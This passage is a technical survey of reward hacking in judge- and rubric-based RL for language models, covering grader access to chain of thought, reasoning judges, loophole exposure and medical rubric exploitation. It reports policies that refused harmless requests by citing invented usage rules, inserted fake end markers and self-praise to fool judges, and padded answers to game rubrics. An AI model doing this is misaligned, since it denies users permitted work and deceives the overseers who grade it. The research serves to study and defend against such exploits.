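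It is still unclear how much any of these rules helps. Measuring this would take two training runs that differ only in the rule, a count of the exploit in each, and a separate check on whether the answers improved. Rubicon's main reported gain is for a whole training recipe, and RIFL's comparison relies on examples. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites He and colleagues' observations as an early sign of the problem and says it has not been studied systematically.

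### Why OpenAI's graders do not see the reasoning

Developers can also look for exploits in the policy's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write before their answer. For example, a policy might write, "I can't get this down to five exclamation marks, so I'll just state that I did." *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this reasoning may reveal what training discourages the model from showing in its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

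If the judge reads the reasoning and penalises such plans, training may produce a policy that cheats just as often and leaves less evidence. The policy could recover its reward by no longer making false claims, but it could also keep making them and stop writing down the plan, which would preserve whatever reward the false claims earn.

OpenAI discovered in 2026 that it had accidentally taken this risk. Its judges, which it calls graders, had access to the chain of thought during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI disclosed this on 7 May, according to the news summary *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, which lists GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models among those affected. The company found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences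 of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. This makes the graders easier to fool, because they can't use what may be the clearest evidence of cheating, but it keeps the reasoning more useful to a separate monitor, whose findings don't feed directly into the reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes tests, during training and before deployment, of how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

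When a monitor finds an exploit, developers can repair the judge or add a criterion that applies only to the answer. This still puts some indirect pressure on the policy to keep exploits out of its reasoning, because exploits that don't appear there are less likely to prompt a repair. But this pressure acts only when developers change something, whereas a grader that read the reasoning would apply it to every rollout.

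## Judges that reason before scoring, and policies that learned to deceive them

A judge can also write out its own reasoning before it gives a verdict. For the party invitation that had to contain exactly five exclamation marks, a judge that reasons first can list the marks, count ten, and fail the answer, whereas a judge that answers immediately has to get the count right in the one step that produces its verdict. On the warfarin question, the reasoning judge can work out what a safe answer must contain and then check whether the rollout contains it.

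Reasoning also makes it worthwhile to run the same judge several times. A preference model gives an answer the same score every time, but a reasoning judge's text is sampled partly at random, so a second attempt may include points that the first missed. Combining several attempts cancels some of the errors.

### Training a judge to reason

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27B judge that writes its own criteria for a question, critiques each answer against them and then grades it from 1 to 10. Before training the judge, the researchers tested whether criteria help. They found that the benefit depends on the quality of the criteria, so the judge has to learn to write good ones. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, Google's Gemma 2 27B was right 59.1% of the time without criteria, 64.0% with criteria it wrote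 itself, and 68.0% with criteria filtered to keep those that had led to correct verdicts. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own criteria and 1.7 points from the filtered ones.

The judge first learns to imitate sampled judgements, after the researchers discard questions that were too easy and judgements that did not rank the best answer first. It then trains with GRPO, receiving a reward of +1 when it gives the best answer the highest grade and −1 otherwise. As with RIFL's judge, a program can check this because the best answer is already labelled in the data.

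DeepSeek-GRM's average accuracy on benchmarks was 67.9% with one sampled judgement and 71.0% when the researchers added up the grades from 32 judgements. Adding grades also reduces ties, since the total can take any value from 32 to 320. Accuracy reached 72.8% when a second model first removed the less reliable half of the judgements. Long reasoning alone was not enough. On a sample of 300 questions, DeepSeek-R1, which was not trained as a judge, did worse than a smaller judge that had completed only the first stage of training.

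In *J1* (2025), Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta trained a similar judge without human labels. For 17,000 requests from real users, a model produced the worse answer by distorting the request and answering the distorted version. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer was an incorrect one. The judge earned a reward of 1 for choosing the better answer. In one variant, it earned the reward only if it chose the better answer in both orders, which reduced the share of verdicts that flipped with the order from 36.8% to 28.7% on one benchmark.

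During training, the J1 judges learned to outline criteria, write their own answer for comparison and recheck the candidate answers for mistakes, usually in 300 to 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The 70B version judged 60.0% of JudgeBench pairs correctly in both orders, up from 48.6% before training. However, JudgeBench contains only fixed answers.

### An experiment with a reference judge

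Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) tested reasoning judges as a source of reward in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used Gao and colleagues' design, in which a strong model's scores replace human judgments. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with visible reasoning. They had it grade answers from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges.

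The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to give gpt-oss-120b's grade immediately. Others, of up to 8B, learned to reproduce its reasoning as well as its grade and then trained further with GRPO, using this reward:

reward = 1 − (judge's grade − reference grade)² ÷ 81

The 81 is the square of the largest possible error, nine points. An exact match earns 1, an error of one point earns 0.99, an error of three points earns 0.89 and an error of nine points earns 0. A judgement without a valid grade earns −1, so the judge loses far more reward by failing to give a grade than by being slightly wrong. That may be why this stage mainly improved the format. The share of malformed judgements, such as those in which the judge repeated itself without stopping, fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

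Liu and colleagues then used GRPO to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the judges' scores. To make the scores more precise, they used the *expected score*, which is the sum of the grades from 0 to 9, each multiplied by the probability that the judge assigns to it. Suppose the judge gives one rollout a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8. Both would get a 7 if only the most likely grade counted, but their expected scores are 7.4 and 7.1, so GRPO can rank them.

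A reasoning judge writes hundreds of tokens about every rollout. Liu and colleagues trained the policy on four machines with eight A100 graphics processors (GPUs) each, and ran the judge on four more. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for the judge. Their reported times imply that training a reasoning judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, not counting gpt-oss-120b's labelling. Scoring one policy's rollouts therefore took more than twice as many GPU-hours as training the judge.

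### Scores that kept rising

Policies trained on immediate-score judges followed the pattern Gao and colleagues found in 2022. Most eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with the 14B judge and the Llama policy, and none of them prevented the fall.

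With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the policies also earned close to the maximum score from their training judge, but this time gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising too. Its scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then steeply. A 1.7B reasoning judge was too weak to produce this result. Its policies got worse late in training, though less so than those trained with a 1.7B immediate-score judge.

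Liu and colleagues found by reading the answers that a reasoning judge of 4B parameters or more does not solve overoptimisation, although these curves alone would suggest that it does.

### What the policy was writing

In 100 inspected answers, the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge used the same strategy throughout. It refused ordinary, harmless requests and justified each refusal by inventing a usage rule that forbade exactly what the user had asked for. It also inserted text suggesting that its answer had ended, followed by an assessment that praised the refusal as correct.

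In an example that Liu and colleagues published in full, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning treated the invented rule as real. The reasoning then followed logically to a score of 9, because the request broke the rule and the answer declined it politely and offered alternatives. It also included a check for manipulation, which found none.

One plausible explanation is that developers train models like gpt-oss-120b to refuse requests that break usage rules. When such a model judges a refusal, it may check whether a rule applies, and the policy's answer supplies one. Reasoning before scoring would then give the judge more opportunity to build on the false premise rather than protect against it.

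The judge's prompt already included defences because policies had tried to manipulate the judges in preliminary experiments. It marked where the answer began and ended, and called for a very low rating if the answer seemed designed to win a high score. After discovering the new strategy, Liu and colleagues tried several times to target it by rewriting the prompt and adding rules to the system prompt, but gpt-oss-120b still did not detect it. Rubicon's and RIFL's developers reported more success with rules against self-praise, but their policies had learned cruder tricks, and a judge can recognise self-praise without knowing which usage rules are real.

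### The same trick on a different judge

The weakness in gpt-oss-120b might have been specific to that model or its prompt, so Liu and colleagues tested the policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for the 250 creative-writing prompts and o3-mini for the 500 harder, mostly technical prompts.

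They also tested a second Llama policy, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compares answers in pairs. The scores below are win rates, adjusted for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 8B policy, judge compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 8B policy, judge scores single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
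| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

On creative writing, an 8B model that had learned to refuse requests beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. A 70B model from the same Llama family won 36.4% of the time. The 8B model had never trained against GPT-4.1, and the benchmark used different prompts and a different judging method from those used in training.

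The policy trained on pairwise comparisons did well on both sets, and without the style adjustment it won 99.2% and 97.2%. It had learned a different strategy, which included adding false signs that the text had ended and repeatedly praising its own answer. It also restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real requirements and marked the opponent down for missing them. The policy still won on the hard prompts, where the benchmark instructs GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging, much as the J1 judges learned to do.

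The transfer has limits, as the two Qwen policies did not reach similar scores on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are also both OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses that another company's model would not have. The benchmark offers Gemini 2.5 as an alternative judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce.

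Even so, the results are a problem for any study that checks its policies only with another model. The Llama policy was useless, yet it scored highly on two tests that looked independent. One used new prompts and a much larger judge than the one it had trained on, and the other was a well-known benchmark with a different judge. RIFL's gain on AdvancedIF and the HealthBench scores in *Rubrics as Rewards* are open to the same doubt, although nobody has shown that those policies deceived their graders.

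Reading a single answer would have exposed a trick this common, but rarer tricks are harder to catch this way. If a policy uses a trick in 1% of its answers, someone who reads a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it entirely. A rising share of refusals on harmless prompts would also have been a warning here, as would the sudden jump in scores after hundreds of steps of slow improvement. Tasks that a program can check help too, because persuasion can't change the result.

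### What made the reasoning judges different

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out which features produced the high reference scores. They measured the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 fixed examples using Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
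|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, immediate score with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning without examples to copy | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning without examples to copy | 85.1 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 40 tokens | 79.9 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | mixed, best for Qwen2.5 |
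| 8B, copied reasoning, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | rose to a very high level |
| 4B, copied long reasoning | 85.9 | rose to a very high level |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers poorly predicted the results of training. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the reference scores of its policies collapsed. The 4B judge with copied reasoning had lower agreement, yet its policies kept scoring higher. The 4B judge that had learned to reason without examples produced the opposite result, though its agreement was less than a point lower.

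Copying the reference judge's reasoning was therefore essential. Liu and colleagues suggest that this detailed supervision teaches a judge more than final grades can, but the refusals point to another explanation. A judge that copies gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, and a policy that exploits those will score well with both judges. A judge that learned to reason in its own way has some flaws that gpt-oss-120b doesn't share, and when the policy exploits those, the scores from gpt-oss-120b fall. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and both may be partly right.

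This would also help explain why immediate-answer judges did better in Raychev and colleagues' experiments, where the reference judge answered immediately too. In both studies, the policies that scored best had trained on judges built like the reference judge.

The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. To train judges with shorter reasoning, Liu and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at lower reasoning settings and kept only judgements that matched its verdict at the highest setting. Policies trained on the 40-token judge reached high training scores sooner and lost more of their reference score. That judge was trained on fewer examples, about 125,000 compared with roughly 165,000 for the others, which may explain some of the difference.

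Rubrics did not substitute for reasoning. The reference judge wrote a rubric for each request, and the 14B judge used it both during its own training and when it scored the policies. Rubrics raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but after training they added only two points. The judge gave a single overall grade, like Gunjal and colleagues' implicit scoring but on a scale from 0 to 9, so the result doesn't show whether separate verdicts on each criterion would have held up better.

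A reasoning judge also needed to be trained to judge. When Liu and colleagues used the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, it soon gave the policies higher scores, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b improved little.

### The cost of comparing pairs

The reasoning and immediate-answer judges differed in the same way when they compared pairs of responses. Each rollout's reward was the share of the other rollouts for the same prompt that it beat. After training, the 8B reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 94.8% of pairs, and the immediate-answer judge agreed on 90.0%. Only the policy trained with the reasoning judge kept a high reference score.

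Pairwise judging takes a lot of compute because the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of rollouts. Eight rollouts need eight single grades but form 28 pairs, and the judge reads two answers for each pair. On the same hardware, training took about six times as long as with single grades, and Liu and colleagues did not attempt larger experiments. They tried pairwise judging with only one starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B.

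### Finding a judge's loopholes before training

Policies can fool judges with much simpler outputs. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that collapsed when the policy began to write only a short opening such as "Solution". A 72B Qwen judge accepted these openings as correct answers. The judge's task was easier than judging an essay or medical advice, because its prompt included the right answer for comparison.

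Reasoning before scoring did not reliably stop judges from accepting empty answers either. Zhao and colleagues tested ten such answers, including single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. When the 72B judge reasoned first and took a majority vote over five attempts, its average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%. With the same method, the rate for a 7B judge from the same family rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

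Retraining the judge worked better. The researchers took 20,000 answers, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7B judge accepted the ten empty answers 0.1% of the time on average and agreed with human verdicts as well as GPT-4o did. None of the ten test answers was among the fragments, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. But a fluent refusal that cites an invented rule is harder to recognise than a fragment with no content.

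To repair a judge in time, developers would like to know which of its flaws a policy will find first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a measure called *exposure*:

exposure = rollouts per step × how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

With the 256 rollouts per step in their experiments, a pattern that appears in 1% of rollouts and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 1.5 times per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.3% of rollouts but that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. The policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, although the second is more likely to fool the judge when it appears.

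Lyu and colleagues tested this on maths problems with a 1.5B policy and seven judges. The policy hardly ever produced the patterns naturally, so they added the patterns to its earlier training data in varying amounts. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, it started with the pattern it had seen most often in that data. Only six of those runs started with the pattern the judge accepted most often. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, and a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in one of three.

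The policy exploited judges only on hard problems, where a rollout that tricked the judge was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. On easy problems, honest answers earned rewards too, so the trick gained a smaller advantage. Scores from 0 to 9 would probably reduce this effect, because a mediocre honest answer would still earn some reward.

Exposure might also help explain why Liu and colleagues' policies improved slowly for so long and then jumped. A pattern that the policy almost never writes earns few rewards at first, so it takes many steps to become common. Lyu and colleagues found that the delay was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

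Blocking one loophole does not make a judge safe. When Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, the policy exploited another pattern each time. Exposure had correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs. This kind of audit can also measure only the patterns that people think to include, and few people would have thought of a refusal that cites a made-up rule.

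## Weak and strong judges on medical and science rubrics

A policy can earn an undeserved reward from a rubric in two ways. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something important, such as whether the rest of the answer is true. A better judge fixes only the first problem. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two separately in training runs on medical and science questions.

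### Two training judges and a panel

The policy in the main runs was Qwen2.5-7B. Its prompts came with rubrics from *RubricHub* (2026), a dataset of about 110,000 model-written rubrics, which average more than 30 criteria for medical prompts. Each run trained on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science prompts, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met. The judge graded all the criteria for an answer in one call and wrote a short explanation of each verdict.

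Within each subject, the runs differed only in the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used to train their policies. The strong one was gpt-oss-120b, which costs substantially more to run. (It was also the reference judge that fell for invented usage rules in the previous section. That trick would probably earn little here, because a refusal can't contain the dozens of specific facts that these rubrics ask for.)

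The researchers checked the results with a panel of three stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which never supplied the training reward. To choose the training judges, they had several candidates grade the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject and compared the candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority vote.

| Judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Wrongly ticks | Wrongly rejects | Macro-F1 against human experts |
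|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 80.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 80.1 |

The first three percentages are shares of all verdicts. Wrong ticks are the more dangerous errors, because a policy can raise its reward by eliciting more of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that the researchers tested as a judge but did not use in training, did much worse than GPT-4o mini, wrongly ticking 37.1% of the medical criteria.

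The last column comes from a separate check, for which medical and science experts marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 against these experts, which is fairly high for this kind of task. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians' macro-F1 against each other on HealthBench ranges from 57 to 73 depending on the theme, although HealthBench uses different criteria. The experts in the separate check marked answers by older GPT-4 models, using rubrics that did not come from RubricHub.

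By this measure, gpt-oss-120b is as close to human experts as the panel that checks it is. The panel is therefore a more convincing reference for the weak judge than for the strong one. When gpt-oss-120b and the panel disagree about a criterion, the human data give little reason to assume that the panel is right.

### Counting the credits that the panel rejects

During training, a policy can get better at answering and better at fooling the judge, and both raise its reward. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy every 25 steps on the same 300 prompts and looked only at what had changed. A criterion is *newly credited* if the training judge ticks it at this checkpoint and did not tick it at the last one. The *exploitation rate* is

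weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. It stays at 40% if only two of the three panel members reject a fifth criterion, so the researchers describe their figures as lower bounds.

Under GPT-4o mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

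A judge with 83% accuracy starts with 39% of its new credits wrong because most answers fail most criteria. Across the panel's verdicts, the untrained policy satisfied about 29% of the medical rubrics by weight. If that share also held for the judge-selection prompts, GPT-4o mini would have marked about 33% of the criteria as met, and nearly a third of those marks would have been wrong before training began.

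Training with the weak judge still improved the medical policy. The researchers computed a reference reward from the panel's unanimous verdicts. The policy's score on it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o mini's own scores kept climbing. This decline was much milder than the collapses in the experiments with preference models.

Some of the rise in the exploitation rate may be due to chance rather than exploitation. As real improvement slows, a larger share of new credits comes from borderline criteria whose verdicts flip by chance between checkpoints, and a weak judge is most likely to get these criteria wrong. But chance flips go both ways, so they can't explain why GPT-4o mini's total score kept rising after the panel's stopped.

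The researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. These policies gave better answers than the 7B one, as measured by reference reward. But the share of new credits that the panel rejected again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, as much as it had with the 7B policy.

The medical policies also took HealthBench every 50 steps. GPT-4.1 graded their answers to the same 1,000 conversations.

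| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The weak-judge policy peaked at step 200 and had lost about 19% of its gain by step 450. (The paper's text puts the loss at 25%, but its scores don't support that.) The strong-judge policy peaked at step 350 and barely changed afterwards.

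At step 50, the two policies had the same score. This may explain an apparently contrary result in *QUBRIC* (2026). *QUBRIC* trained a 32B Qwen policy with each of three judges: a 32B Qwen model, a 235B one and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The three resulting policies were about equally good, and the one trained with the smallest judge scored highest on two of three tests. The paper lists only 60 training steps for that kind of run, so exploitation may not have had time to develop. Its rubrics also spell out the content the judge should look for, so the judge doesn't need to know the subject, and a 32B judge may apply them almost as well as a larger one.

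### How the judges went wrong

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on what the training judge had failed to check. A smaller model sorted those sentences into three types of error. The examples in this table are invented.

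| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Advises against ibuprofen and explains the bleeding risk | "He shouldn't take ibuprofen." |
| Inferring content that isn't stated | 34.6% | Says he should keep taking his warfarin | "Ibuprofen isn't safe with warfarin, so choose another painkiller." |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | Names black stools as a sign of internal bleeding | "Painkillers can upset the stomach and bowels." |

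The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, and those proportions hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have exploited the same few weaknesses throughout.

Clearer grading instructions might not help much. The judge's prompt already included an instruction to reject a criterion if any required part was missing, but the most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases, was crediting an answer that met only one of two required conditions.

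Banning a particular phrase wouldn't remove these errors either, because "choose another painkiller" is normal medical advice. Models also often write vague sentences like this before training starts, so if Lyu and colleagues are right about which loopholes policies find first, this should be one of the earliest.

The classification is based on the assumption that the panel was right, because GPT-5.4, itself a panel member, was told to explain why the training judge had been fooled. Some cases of the second type must be matters of interpretation. For example, a doctor might well accept "choose another painkiller" as telling the family not to change the warfarin.

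### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Calculating the exploitation rate requires verdicts from three frontier models at every checkpoint, which many developers can't afford. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalisation gap*, which doesn't require a judge.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric into the policy's system prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable those answers are under the same policy, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it. The gap is

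average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

The answers are usually more probable with the rubric present, so the gap is normally negative. Suppose the averages are −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, so the gap is −0.3. If training raises the first average to −0.9 and the second stays the same, the gap shrinks to −0.1. The policy has become more likely to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it would write when given the rubric. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

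This works only if the answers written with the rubric stay good, since the gap could also close because they got worse. They did stay good in the weak-judge medical run, where the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint and never scored the policy's ordinary answers above 0.38. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score the policy reached without it during training. Much of that must be copying, because about half the weight in these rubrics is on criteria that state a specific fact the answer should contain.

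In all four main runs, the gap followed the reference reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak. The training reward under the weak judge kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so it didn't show when the reference reward had peaked. The researchers also compared the two signals as ways to choose a checkpoint for the 7B, 14B and 32B medical policies. On a scale of 100, the checkpoints chosen by the gap were at most 0.13 points below the best available reference reward, while those chosen by the training reward were 0.45 to 1.81 points below. The improvement is small, but stopping the 7B run at the gap's peak would also have avoided nearly half the training.

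The gap measures only how thoroughly the policy has absorbed the rubric. If the rubric is poor, a policy can absorb it perfectly and still write worse answers. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so it gave no signal to stop.

### Better with the rubric, worse without it

To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the untrained Qwen model on 500 prompts. The panel judged each pair of answers both with and without the rubric. It preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't.

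A separate breakdown leaves out the prompts where either method produced a tie. On 304 of the remaining 432 prompts (70%), the panel chose the trained policy when judging with the rubric and the untrained model when judging without it. The opposite happened on eight prompts.

In the rubric-free comparison, each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. It rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave an overall rating. These are the average ratings.

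| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The same three models produced both sets of verdicts, so the reversal can't be due to a lack of ability in the judge. Training with the panel as the judge instead of gpt-oss-120b would probably have produced a policy with the same faults, at far greater expense.

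The overall rating fell less when the training judge was stronger. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The science run with the strong judge did best of the four, but its trained policy still won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the model it had started from.

This makes the HealthBench results above look less reassuring. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, so the strong-judge policy's rising score shows that it learned to meet more criteria, not necessarily that its answers improved. The panel's overall rating of those answers, given without rubrics, fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41.

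Longer answers may account for much of the policy's gain in score. Its HealthBench answers grew from about 2,070 to 3,440 characters. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), a newer version, HealthBench Professional, adjusts for length by deducting 0.0000294 for every character beyond 2,000, and the report applies a rate of 0.0000784 to the benchmark's hardest conversations. Neither rate is meant for the standard test, but at those rates the extra length would lower the score by 0.04 to 0.11, compared with a total gain of about 0.10.

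### What the rubrics pay for

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward adding material but do little to discourage adding the wrong material. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. *Presence-based* criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. *Absence-based* criteria cover things it should avoid, such as false statements or fabricated details. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

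Training changed the policy in a similar way. The share of presence-based criteria it satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add these easily, since "speak to a healthcare provider" fits almost any medical answer. Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

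Suppose a warfarin rubric offers nine points for specific content and one for containing no false statements. The policy adds a paragraph on six other ways to treat a sore knee. Three of them match criteria and two are medically wrong, so the paragraph gains three points and loses one. Further false statements lose no more points, because a yes-or-no criterion can only fail once. Although a rubric's writer can list the facts a good answer needs, they can't anticipate every mistake a future policy might make.

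The evidence for this explanation is correlational. The researchers compared the policy's answers to the same prompt at eight checkpoints, so that differences in difficulty between prompts would not distort the result. Answers that satisfied more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect showed almost no correlation with the number of criteria satisfied (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come mainly from saying more. However, length, number of claims and rubric scores all increase over a training run, so they would correlate even if none of them affected the others.

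Two later experiments changed the reward directly, and their results complicate this explanation. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, repeated the set-up with the same policy, medical rubrics and rubric-free prompt, but a different training judge. The pattern was almost the same, with presence-based satisfaction rising by 15.0 points and absence-based satisfaction falling by 3.2. With GPT-5.4 as the rubric-free judge, the trained policy won only 3.1% of comparisons with the untrained model. They then trained another policy with more weight on the absence-based criteria. This should have helped a lot if the imbalance in weight were the main cause, but the win rate rose only to 8.5%, and on HealthBench prompts it fell from 7.1% to 6.3%. Perhaps the absence-based criteria are too few or too narrow to cover the errors that training introduces, in which case extra weight on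 them would do little.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the decline in answer quality to the weighted sum, in which easy extras can offset a missed essential. It tested medical policies on physician-written criteria not used in their training. The untrained 4B model scored 54.1, a policy trained on the weighted sum scored 26.0, and one trained with implicit scoring of the same criteria scored 36.7. Combining the verdicts differently therefore prevented part of the fall, but most of it remained. Answer length seems to matter less than it first appears, since a policy held to 42% shorter answers scored only 27.1.

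### How far to trust the rubric-free judges

No doctors or scientists compared the trained policies' answers with the untrained model's, so the finding that the answers got worse depends on the rubric-free judges, and their prompt favoured that finding. Under the prompt, a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is sensible, but the trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long as the untrained model's. Two of the five qualities, concision and relevance, also explicitly penalize padding.

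Other rubric-free judges have disagreed with one another more than Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two of them to compare trained and untrained models. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of pairs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%. In science, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%, so a researcher who had used only one of these judges could have reported either a large improvement or a large decline. The panel's three members each preferred the untrained model on 68% to 73% of medical prompts, although they all followed the same judging prompt.

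Judges may also overstate how strongly one model is preferred over another. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had language models and specialist physicians compare the same pairs of answers. They generally agreed on which AI system was best but ranked the others differently, and the language models' results were more lopsided than the physicians'. If the same is true here, the real preference for the untrained model may be weaker than 78.4%.

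A judge's preference for its own writing is probably less of a concern here, because both answers in the comparison came from versions of Qwen2.5-7B and the panel included no Qwen model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found this bias when they had eight models rank one another's answers to 620 clinical questions. Every model placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average, and the bias persisted with and without a rubric.

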